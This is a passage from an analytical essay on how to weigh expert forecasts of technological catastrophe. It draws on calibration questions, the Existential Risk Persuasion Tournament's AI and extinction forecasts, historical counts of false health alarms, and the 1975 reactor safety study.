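Hanea and Nane prefer calibration questions about the same subject as the questions of interest, with answers that will appear soon after the experts respond. A question that a government report due next month will answer is ideal. Existing results that the experts have not seen are a reasonable substitute, and so are forthcoming results from a neighbouring subject. Existing results from a neighbouring subject are a last resort.

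For a new technology, questions with known answers may exist only for a neighbouring subject. Analysts who wanted to know how a parasite would affect a species of oyster had no data on that combination, so they asked experts about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. As in the test of written cases in the previous section, each question keeps part of the suspected cause and changes the rest.

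For mirror bacteria, an analyst could start with the measurement she would make if she could, such as how quickly immune cells clear the bacteria from blood. She could then look for parts of it that a laboratory has already measured but not published. She might ask experts what share of a mirror protein survives a day in human serum, or how much glycerol a soil sample contains, since a mirror bacterium could feed on it.

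The questions should require judgement rather than memory, and should take the same form as the questions of interest. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more. The analyst should choose questions whose answers depend on different causes, so that a single surprise doesn't affect them all. She should also record the features they share, such as the laboratory, the organism and the year, so that she can estimate how many independent questions the set is equivalent to. She will probably need a specialist to help write the questions, and that specialist can't then serve on the panel.

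### Why good scores may not extend to catastrophes

Even with ideal questions, the calibration score tests only the 5%, 50% and 95% values, but a catastrophe may have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or less. If events that an expert rates at 1 in 1,000 actually happen 1 time in 50, there is still an 82% chance that none will occur across ten questions. Her score could be excellent even if her estimate of the catastrophe's probability was too low by a factor of 20.

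The way the pooled distribution is built can rule out a catastrophe. Suppose the experts' 5% and 95% values for deaths from an accident run from 0 to 1,000. With the usual extra 10% of that range added at each end, the scale stops at 1,100. The pool then gives no probability to 10,000 deaths, even if every expert thinks it possible. An official who cares about such an outcome has to ask the experts about it directly.

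That is a different task, and Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one task carries over. They cite studies in which experts who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how closely two quantities were related. Estimates of how likely a catastrophe is often depend on that second kind of judgement. For example, an engineer at the chemical plant described earlier might know how often each part fails but miss that the same dirt causes both failures, and so greatly underestimate the chance of an explosion.

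A bad score is a stronger reason to distrust an expert than a good score is to trust one. If Frank's 90% ranges miss the true value 70% of the time on completed battery tests, an official has little reason to rely on his estimate of the risk of a disaster that has never happened. Grace's good score removes that reason for doubt, but it does not show that she can tell a 1-in-1,000 danger from a 1-in-50 one.

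## Whether accuracy on near events carries over to distant risks

An official could ask experts to forecast events over the next two or three years, see whose forecasts came true, and trust those people's worries about the rest of the century. This looks like a more direct test than calibration questions. If Grace predicted the results of next year's battery tests correctly and Frank did not, Grace's fear of a disaster in 2060 would seem to deserve more weight than Frank's lack of concern.

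Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments helped show that some people are better than others at short-run forecasting. They identified the superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts were unusually accurate. But Tetlock claims little for short-run accuracy as a guide to distant risks. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes*, he says that forecasting practice carries over to new questions to some extent, but most when they closely resemble the old ones. Nassim Taleb and other critics accused his research programme of using "sports-like tournaments" to estimate the risk of extreme events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) replied that this had never been the programme's purpose.

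Testing the shortcut takes near and distant forecasts from the same people. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected both.

### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. These must have included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though accounts differ. Rose Hadshar reverses the two figures in a post written with the institute, but the post's own table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the questions about artificial intelligence (AI), more than the 80 it reports in total. About 30 of the experts specialized in AI, and others in fields such as nuclear weapons and biological risks.

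Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them online in separate teams of experts and superforecasters, before the organizers mixed the two groups. Most participants spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

Nobody could be rewarded for correctly predicting human extinction, so the organizers paid for accuracy on questions with answers by 2030 and for written arguments that helped other people forecast. For questions about later dates, they scored participants on how well they predicted the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters.

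The table shows median forecasts for 2100 from Hadshar and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people remained. The experts in the AI rows are the AI specialists.

| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
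| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 12% | 2.1% |
| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Months of debate did not narrow these gaps much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when their forecasts will not be tested for decades. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. This pattern is consistent with their explanation, but also with a sincere belief that AI will become dangerous only once it is much more capable.

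The discussions may also have been poor. One participant, commenting under the institute's announcement, recalled that teammates were mostly anonymous, notes were hasty and replies took more than a week. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament is weak evidence that the two sides could never agree. It does show that an official cannot count on learning which side is right from a few months of paid argument.

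### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of the participants.

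The groups were equally accurate overall, but not on every subject. Four of the questions were about how well AI systems would do on tests: a set of competition mathematics problems (MATH), a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects (MMLU), a test of reading comprehension on long passages (QuALITY), and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group assigned to what happened.

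| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Progress surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. The same rapid improvement in AI systems lay behind all four outcomes, so they are not independent. If they count as a single question, the evidence favours the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the ratios between the columns would give about 65 to 1, but that would be valid only if the outcomes were independent.

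In climate technology, by contrast, both superforecasters and experts overestimated progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

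The experts in each field expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture. An official who saw only the AI results might conclude that the AI experts knew more, when they may only have shared a tendency among experts to expect fast progress in their own field.

Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. It may have been slightly more accurate than the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

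The no-change rule shows why accuracy on near events is a weak reason to trust a forecast of distant risks. The rule did well on hydrogen prices, but applied to extinction it gives a probability of zero every year. Its record on hydrogen prices would not persuade anyone to accept that figure.

### What a correlation near zero means

The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. So keeping only the most accurate forecasters would leave much the same disagreement about those risks.

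Short-run skill may still be useful for long-run questions. Testing this would require comparing forecasters' short-run accuracy with their long-run accuracy, which will not be known for decades. The institute could compare short-run accuracy only with long-run opinions. An official would have had some reason to prefer low estimates if skilled forecasters had mostly given them, but these forecasters did not lean toward either high or low estimates.

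The more skilled forecasters might still have leaned one way without the data showing it. With 169 people, a true correlation of 0.1 would usually not be statistically significant. Luck in the scores also makes the observed correlation smaller. If only 30% of the variation in scores came from lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.4 between skill and opinion would appear as about 0.22. The range of skill was narrow too, since everyone had volunteered for a demanding tournament and few were as inaccurate as the public. In a group with half the usual spread of skill, a correlation of 0.4 shrinks to about 0.21, before luck reduces it further.

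Questions about disasters that did not happen provide almost no evidence about which forecaster is right. Suppose Helen gives each of many independent disasters a 1% chance of happening by 2025, and Ivan gives each 0.1%. When one fails to happen, the evidence favours Ivan by 0.999 to 0.99, a ratio of about 1.009. It would take about 250 such questions to favour him by ten to one. On a list of 38 such questions, Helen and Ivan would receive almost identical scores despite their tenfold disagreement about the danger.

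The largest difficulty is that near and distant questions require different knowledge. Someone who follows AI laboratories closely may forecast AI systems' test scores for next year well. To forecast extinction, she must also judge whether an advanced system would have a reason to harm people, whether it could reach people in remote places, and how well people would defend themselves. The teams argued about all of these points, and test scores have little bearing on them.

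A survey after the tournament gives an idea of how much this matters. The superforecasters who replied had given a median chance of 0.225% to extinction from AI by 2100, and the AI experts 2%. The organizers asked both groups to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI cheap and capable enough to replace human labour fully, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose to 1% and the experts' to 6%. The experts' median was still six times as high, compared with about nine times before, though the wording of the questions differed slightly and only 23 experts answered. Superforecasters could therefore admit that they had badly underestimated the pace of AI and still disagree with the experts about most of the danger.

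People who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological risks and nuclear war, and the correlation was strong. This may reflect a general outlook on the world rather than anything specific to the three technologies, in which case the concern is poorly targeted. But the correlation could also be justified, since someone who expects AI to help people make biological weapons should worry more about both.

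More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, including some on global temperature and deaths from epidemics. The answers will show whether people who forecast well over two or three years also forecast well over eight. That will be a better test of whether accuracy carries over to distant risks, though 2030 is still a long way from 2100.

### Forecasts over decades

A few long-range forecasts are now old enough to check. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) analysed predictions made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. They chose things that seldom change, to give forecasters a fair chance. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

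This is more encouraging than Tetlock's 2005 book, in which specialists did about as well as well-informed amateurs. One plausible reason for the difference between nuclear weapons and borders is that a country usually needs many years to build a bomb, and specialists can recognize the reactors, enrichment plants and motives well in advance, whereas a border can move within months of a government's collapse. If so, how far ahead experts can see depends on whether the cause of the harm develops both slowly and visibly, unlike asbestos disease, which develops slowly but out of sight. An official can ask whether this condition holds for any technology.

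Forecasts of inventions have a poorer record. In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. A panel of eight experts later rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate (Muehlhauser, 2016, *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). Kahn and Wiener were right about the widespread use of computers in business, but wrong about human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

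Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the predictions. Muehlhauser thinks they expected that many to come true, though this is not obvious, because they denied that the book was trying to predict any particular aspect of the future. They also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or chances of 17% to 83%, so they must have given the first list higher chances. If he is right, they were extremely overconfident.

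It is unclear whether 45% was a poor result for 1967, because nobody asked other experts about the same innovations. The record still matters to anyone worried about a future technology, since the harm can occur only if the technology arrives. For example, a geologist who feared fallout from nuclear excavation in 1967 had a well-targeted concern about something that never became routine.

Even with a list of past predictions, people can disagree about who was accurate. An admirer of the futurist Ray Kurzweil scored a list of his predictions as 86% correct, but the blogger Dan Luu scored the same list at 7%. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but Caplan had mostly bet against other people's bad predictions. Like the no-change rule, this approach can produce an excellent record without identifying a new danger. Luu found that people with deep knowledge of a subject did better than futurists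 with one big idea. But he admits that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, so he may have overlooked knowledgeable people who were wrong.

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for better records and concluded that we can learn little from past exercises, partly because so many forecasts were too vague to score. The evidence does not justify treating every forecast beyond ten years as a guess, or trusting one because the forecaster was accurate over two years.

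### Questions along the way

An official can ask about earlier events that might lead to the harm, instead of waiting until 2100. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose arranging such questions in a tree, in which each answer leads to further questions. In their example, which uses invented figures, the first question is whether AI will do well on a set of programming problems by 2030, the next is whether the world economy will grow by more than 15% a year by 2045, and the last is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070.

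| Programming test by 2030 | Chance of growth above 15% | Chance of catastrophe with such growth | Chance of catastrophe without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does well (50%) | 45% | 20% | 8% |
| AI does not (50%) | 10% | 5% | 1% |

If AI does well on the test, the chance of catastrophe is 0.45 × 20% plus 0.55 × 8%, or 13.4%. If it does not, the same calculation gives 1.4%. The overall chance is halfway between them, at 7.4%. Someone who holds these views should therefore nearly double her estimate as soon as she learns that AI did well on the test, or cut it by four-fifths if she learns that it did not.

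To compare possible questions, Karger and colleagues divide the gap between the two average estimates by how much forecasters disagree within each branch, measured by the standard deviation. Here the gap is 12 percentage points, so if the standard deviations averaged 4 points, the ratio would be 3. The ratio would be close to zero for a question about whether the Boston Red Sox will win the World Series, because the answer would not change anyone's estimate of the risk.

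A question with a high ratio is not useful if the event almost never happens. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would greatly raise fears of a wider nuclear war, but it is so unlikely that an official might never learn anything from the question. A naval clash in the South China Sea is far more likely, though it would change estimates much less. The ratio also depends entirely on what forecasters believe about how events in the tree are linked. If they all wrongly think that a programming test is related to catastrophe, a question about the test will still score well.

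A more serious problem is that people who disagree about a distant risk may agree about every earlier event they can observe. The participants most and least worried about AI gave surprisingly similar forecasts on 45 of the tournament's shorter-run indicators. If both sides give an event a 60% chance, neither gains credibility over the other when it happens.

To decide between worried scientists and sceptics, an official has to find questions on which they differ. For example, scientists worried about mirror bacteria might give a 70% chance that immune cells will fail to clear particles coated with mirror proteins, while sceptics give 30%. If the cells do fail, the result favours the worried scientists by 7 to 3. Three independent results of that kind would favour them by almost 13 to 1. The two sides are best placed to write such questions together, because each knows which results would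 count against the other.

Conditional forecasts, which ask how likely the harm is if something else happens, help to show where people disagree. The question about artificial general intelligence showed that most of the gap would remain even if everyone expected such AI by 2070. An official can also check the answers for consistency immediately. Someone who gives a technology a 50% chance of arriving, and a 10% chance of causing a disaster if it does, cannot consistently put the chance of that disaster at 1%.

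A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never comes about. It is also easy to mistake a sign of danger for a cause. For example, a forecaster who expects governments to ban research on mirror bacteria only after an accident might think an outbreak more likely if there is a ban, which would make the ban look harmful. Karger and colleagues suggest asking what would happen if governments adopted a policy immediately, with everything else unchanged. This removes the confusion, but no government will adopt a policy that way, so events can never show whether the answer was right.

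### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring, which scores people on how well they predict one another's forecasts, gives results within days. The organizers divide accurate forecasters into separate teams that cannot confer, and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. If each team expects the other to study the question carefully and honestly, its best guess at the other's answer is its own best guess at the truth. An earlier experiment by Karger and others found that forecasts made this way on short-run questions were often as accurate as direct forecasts of events.

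We don't know whether the same holds for distant risks, and the tournament gives some reason for doubt. Participants who predicted others well tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among all superforecasters and 0.088% among the fifth who predicted others best. Among AI experts it was 3% overall and 0.24% for the best fifth, though that group had only five people.

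The superforecasters' higher scores are weak evidence that the risk is low. Hadshar points out that the advantage came from predicting other superforecasters' forecasts, and that they were no better than the experts at predicting experts' forecasts. Superforecasters are a fairly small group who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, so they may have scored higher because they knew their friends' opinions rather than because they understood the risk.

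The method also discourages people from using knowledge that others lack. Suppose an engineer finds a flaw in a reactor that no colleague has noticed. To score well, she has to predict her colleagues' low estimates of the risk. The tournament's organizers asked people for their own forecasts as well as their predictions of other people's, and an official should do the same. If the engineer's two answers differed widely, the official would have reason to ask what she had found.

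## Counting past alarms about technologies

An official who cannot yet tell whether today's worried experts are right can check how earlier alarms turned out. Two counts of false alarms gave very different results. The sociologist Allan Mazur judged 13 of 31 public warnings to be false. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter published by the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases in which critics had complained of false alarms or needless regulation, and agreed with the critics in only four. An official who wants to use either count as a base rate first needs to know how the researchers chose their cases and what they meant by "false".

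### Thirty-one health warnings

Mazur took his cases from a collection by Edward Lawless, who led a project in the 1970s to find episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. The team found more than 200 and picked 45 to study in detail. They wanted a representative selection but did not follow strict criteria, and they left out routine accidents and dangers at work. Lawless published the cases in 1977, before scientists had settled many of them, so he had little chance to favour alarms that later proved right or wrong.

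According to a grant summary on Grantome, Mazur planned to re-evaluate more than 40 cases. His 2004 book covers 31 health warnings from 1948 to 1971, including ones about fluoridation, birth control pills and nuclear weapons tests. He judged each one against what scientists learned over the next 30 years. This method works only if scientists eventually agree, and Mazur thinks they often do. For example, they now broadly accept that CFCs destroy ozone, and research has not supported the claim that power lines noticeably increase leukaemia.

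He found 18 true warnings and 13 false ones, so 58% were true. With so few cases, the 95% range runs from about 41% to 74%, even if the list is a fair sample.

Mazur then looked for signs people could have seen at the time that a warning was true, and the clearest was its source. Warnings that reached the press as ordinary research from a recognized scientific institution were true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners. Resources' magazine review of the book, also titled *True Warnings and False Alarms*, reports two other findings. A warning was more likely to be true if it appeared alone than if the news was already full of other health threats. Warnings that journalists or their sources had hyped were true about as often as the rest.

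A likelihood ratio compares how often true and false warnings showed the sign, so it is different from "twice as often". In an invented example that fits Mazur's totals, 15 of the warnings came from ordinary research and 12 of those were true, compared with 6 of the other 16. Research then produced 67% of the true warnings and 23% of the false ones, a likelihood ratio of 2.9. The 95% range would run from about 1 to 8, so the sign could be nearly useless or very informative. Other splits also fit the totals. The ratio would be 2.2 if 20 warnings came from research and 15 of those were true, and 6.5 if 10 came from research and 9 were true.

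The result on publicity is weaker than it sounds. If promoters had hyped 70% of the true warnings and 40% of the false ones, a study of 31 cases would miss the difference more often than not. Mazur also examined several signs, including the biases of a warning's main supporters, and each additional sign tested on so few cases raises the chance that one will separate true warnings from false ones by luck.

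Mazur's signs would have failed in the most famous case, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962), which turned many people against the insecticide DDT. Carson had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen, and her book came soon after a false alarm about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about the drug thalidomide. An official relying on the signs would have counted both her role and the book's timing against her warning, yet DDT did harm wildlife.

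### Eighty-eight alleged overreactions

The Agency's first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) contained only cases in which people had warned of a danger and nobody had acted to prevent it. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner describe a more thorough search, first reported in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The researchers searched the literature for complaints about over-regulation and health scares, and interviewed people from universities, companies, campaign groups and think tanks. A few books, several of them by critics of regulation, supplied most of the 88 cases.

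They counted a case as a regulatory false positive only if authorities had suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, for example with a ban, a restriction or a warning label, and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. On the scale they borrowed from climate science, "high confidence" means at least 67%.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
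| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | 4 | Saccharin |

In a risk-risk trade-off, reducing one danger may increase another. Nitrites, for example, prevent botulism in bacon but can form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 American regulators ordered producers to use less nitrite and add a compound that blocks the carcinogens, rather than banning nitrites. This response was sensible whether or not the original alarm was justified.

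These categories are better for judging regulators than for judging experts. The fear that the MMR vaccine causes autism was wrong, but it counts as an unregulated alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections, has the same label. On nuclear power, Hansen and Tickner say that critics who dismiss the danger of accidents overlook radioactive waste and the cost of electricity. Those may be good reasons not to build a reactor, but they do not show whether engineers who feared accidents were right.

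Two of the four accepted false positives were about technologies. Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, gave rats bladder cancer, and in 1977 the United States decided to require a warning label. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism in rats appears irrelevant in humans. Food irradiation kills bacteria and pests. American regulators withdrew permission for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving young. They approved no further uses until the 1980s. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat.

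The other two concerned outbreaks of disease. In 1971, the US Department of Agriculture decided that farmers should plant more corn because it expected southern corn leaf blight to destroy much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather. The other was the swine flu programme of 1976.

### Swine flu as a false alarm

The influenza specialists had several reasons to worry besides the virus's resemblance to the 1918 virus. New strains typically appeared in small numbers towards the end of one flu season and returned in force the next, and the Fort Dix outbreak fitted this pattern. One theory held that major epidemics came every 11 years, and the United States had had epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Another held that dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years, and almost 60 had passed since 1918. No one had seen a new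 strain appear without a major epidemic following.

Each of these arguments was weaker than it looked. Three epidemics provide only two intervals, which is very little evidence for an 11-year cycle. Laboratories were also unlikely to notice a new strain that infected a few people and vanished, so the specialists were estimating how often new strains cause epidemics from a list made up mostly of strains that had caused one.

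While the programme was under way, English researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms. A study of monkeys also suggested that the disease was mild. The programme continued until reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome stopped it. By mid-December the Center for Disease Control had heard of 107 cases, including six deaths. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, and the government paid $83 million in compensation.

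Hansen and Tickner score the programme as a false positive because the virus did not return, although most of the committee's members had privately thought a pandemic unlikely. Both researchers think it "not at all obvious" that the decision was wrong. President Ford had said he wanted to "gamble on the side of caution", and planting extra corn was a similar bet. An analyst interested in technologies might therefore keep only the saccharin and irradiation cases.

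### Why 13 of 31 and 4 of 88 do not conflict

Mazur counted false warnings among those that had made the news, while Hansen and Tickner counted proven regulatory mistakes among cases that critics had already called mistakes. One would expect the critics' list to contain more false alarms than a newspaper archive, so Hansen and Tickner's low count must come mostly from their stricter test.

The cranberry scare of 1959 is on both lists. Resources' account of Mazur's book lists it as a false alarm, but Hansen and Tickner put it among their 32 undecided cases. Without those cases, their share of false positives is 4 of 56, or 7%. If all 32 proved harmless and authorities had restricted every one, the share would be 36 of 88, or 41%, which is close to Mazur's 42% only by coincidence. Their share of false positives therefore depends heavily on how the undecided cases are resolved.

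The 28 "real risks" are also open to dispute. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the original study called highly uncertain risks real without evidence of harm. For example, he said it treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and treated disputed statistical associations as causes. The list gives him some support, since it counts the seasoning monosodium glutamate as a real risk alongside PCBs and global warming. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases slightly differently, but remain confident that genuine false positives are few.

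Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, a presentation for Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, treats risk assessment like a medical test. In his example, the assessment detects 99% of real risks and clears 80% of harmless products. If 80% of the products examined were dangerous, about 5% of the resulting restrictions would be needless. That share would rise to 17% if half the products were dangerous, and to 79% if only 5% were. Regulators could therefore keep the share below 5% only if most of the products they examined were dangerous or if they cleared much more than 80% of the harmless ones.

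Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced. Their study shows that critics of regulation have often chosen poor examples, but it cannot show how often regulators overreact, because its 88 cases are not a sample of regulations.

### Re-scoring mobile phones

Hansen and Tickner left mobile phones undecided because there was little evidence about long-term use. Most reviews up to about 2010 concluded that phones were probably harmless for the first ten years of use. But some pooled studies found that people who had used phones for longer had more gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on the side of the head where they held the phone. Such studies rely on patients' memories of past calls, and a patient who knows which side her tumour is on may exaggerate how often she held the phone there.

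In 2011, the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the radio waves from phones as possibly carcinogenic. Later evidence in humans has been more reassuring. In 2024, Maria Feychting and colleagues reported on more than 250,000 people in five countries who had described their phone use before any tumour appeared, and found no link between hours of calls and brain tumours. The same year, Ken Karipidis and colleagues reviewed the human studies for the World Health Organization. They concluded with moderate certainty that phone use probably does not increase the risk of brain tumours, and found no increase after ten or more years of use. The main evidence of a risk comes from animals. In 2018, the US National Toxicology Program reported heart tumours in male rats exposed to high levels of phone radiation, but a cancer in rats need not occur in people, as the saccharin case showed.

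The warning about mobile phones and brain tumours now looks false by Mazur's method, although researchers cannot exclude a very small risk or one that takes many decades to appear. By Hansen and Tickner's definition, it is an unregulated alarm where governments only advised caution, but it could be a regulatory false positive in Belgium, which restricted sales of phones designed for children under seven. The Belgian classification depends on whether "moderate certainty" amounts to 67% confidence.

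### Asbestos and the warnings nobody heeded

Asbestos, a case in the Agency's first volume, illustrates the opposite error. In 1898, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that asbestos dust was harming workers and that its particles were sharp and jagged. In 1906, the London doctor Montague Murray told a government inquiry about an asbestos worker who had died with scarred lungs. In 1930, Edward Merewether and Charles Price reported such scarring in about a quarter of 363 asbestos workers they had examined. Britain introduced dust controls the following year, but only for some factory work. It did not ban white asbestos, the last type in common use, until 1999.

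Deane was right to worry about people inhaling the particles, because that does cause the damage. She could not have judged the size of the danger accurately, since nobody yet knew that asbestos causes cancer. An official who dismissed her because she could not estimate the number of deaths would have ignored the useful part of her warning.

Lists of past alarms count the history of asbestos differently. Mazur's cases include it, according to the Resources for the Future seminar notice *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* (2004). But the period he covers begins half a century after Deane's report, so his list cannot show how long people had ignored the danger. Hansen and Tickner list asbestos twice, as a real risk in schools and as an unregulated alarm in hair dryers.

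Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false positives are rare compared with ignored dangers. They suggest that courts and slow procedures discourage early action, and that some companies pay experts to cast doubt on risks. These are plausible reasons why regulators might act too late more often than too early, but the Agency's cases cannot show how rare false positives are, because the editors of the first volume selected only ignored warnings. Hansen and Tickner add that people may discover over-regulation quickly. That was true of swine flu, which had not returned within a year, but for irradiation the discovery took more than a decade.

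### What the lists leave out

Mazur's 58% is the chance that a publicized warning was true, not the base rate of harmful technologies. An official who starts from 58% and then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for expert worry may count the same warning twice.

She also cannot calculate that likelihood ratio from a list of warnings, because Mazur's counts fit very different ratios equally well. If 1,000 technologies came into use in the period Mazur studied and 50 were seriously harmful, experts and others warned about 18 of the 50 harmful ones (36%) and 13 of the 950 harmless ones (1.4%), a ratio of 26. If there were only 100 technologies and 40 were harmful, the ratio would be 2.1.

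Some alarms are missing because everyone forgot them. A warning that fades within a week rarely gets into a book, and many of these were probably false. If Mazur's period had another 30 forgotten alarms, 25 of them false, the share of true warnings would fall from 58% to 38%. The forgotten ones may also include true warnings that came too early.

Lists of past warnings also omit harms that nobody predicted. Around 1980, highly absorbent tampons caused cases of toxic shock syndrome, a dangerous bacterial illness. There had been no public alarm about this risk. Omitting such cases makes experts look better at spotting danger than they are.

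Reporters seldom quote a toxicologist who examined a product and found nothing to worry about, and other experts may worry without saying so. An analyst therefore cannot tell from a public warning whether one expert in two shared the concern or one in fifty.

### Building a fairer list

- Start with technologies instead of alarms. A list of every food additive approved in one decade, for example, would include those that nobody feared and those that caused unexpected harm. The analyst can then look up what experts said about each.
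- If only warnings are available, take them from a record made before the outcomes were known, as Lawless's mostly was. Use all of them or a random sample, because even a careful person tends to choose memorable cases.
- Write down what the experts originally feared, including the size of the harm if they gave one, and score that claim. If a product feared as a carcinogen damages the liver instead, enter a false alarm about cancer and a missed danger to the liver.
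- Decide in advance whether asbestos is one case or several, and record when the first warning appeared.
- Require equally strong evidence before calling a risk real or absent. Keep the undecided cases, and report how the result changes if they all prove harmful or all prove harmless.
- Ask one person to record the early signs without knowing the outcome, and another to judge the outcome without seeing the signs. Otherwise someone who knows that a warning was true may remember its source as more respectable than it was.
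- Record separately whether anyone acted on the warning, because a harm that never appeared may have been prevented.

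## Comparing expert risk estimates with what happened: reactors, climate and epidemics

Most of the warnings on Mazur's list and on Hansen and Tickner's came without numbers, so an analyst can score them only as true or false. In a few fields, experts estimated how often an accident would happen, how fast the planet would warm or how many people would die. An analyst can measure how far off these estimates were and in which direction.

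### The 1975 estimate for reactors

In the 1950s the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts to estimate the chance of the worst accident it could imagine, in which a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. The experts put it at around one in a million per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year), according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The Commission admitted that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would.

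The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced such polling with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, led about 60 people for three years. They could not estimate the risk by counting accidents, because American reactors of the relevant type had run for only about 200 reactor-years without melting any fuel. With 95% confidence, that record rules out only rates of fuel melting above about 1 in 67 reactor-years.

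Rasmussen's team therefore calculated the risk from the smaller failures that could lead to a core melt, using event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a burst pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one system to the pumps, valves and people that could cause it. The team estimated how often each failure happens, multiplied the probabilities along every path that ended in a melted core, and added up the paths. The total was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With 100 reactors, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

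The calculation represented operators by their error rates, alongside the failure rates of pumps and pipes. Failures with a common cause were harder to handle. Suppose two pumps each fail once in 1,000 attempts. Both will fail together once in a million attempts if their failures are independent, but once in 1,000 if whatever stops one always stops the other. Where the team could not calculate the dependence, it took the geometric mean of the two extremes, here about 1 in 32,000. This made some allowance for common causes, but it was not based on evidence of how strong they were.

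In 1978 a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis said it could not tell whether the probabilities in the reactor safety study WASH-1400 were too high or too low, but it thought the error bounds were "greatly understated", partly because of common causes of failure. A 1981 article in *Nuclear Technology*, also titled *WASH-1400*, replied that experience with reactors around the world and in the US Navy showed that the study could not have underestimated the probability of a core melt.

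### Counting core melts

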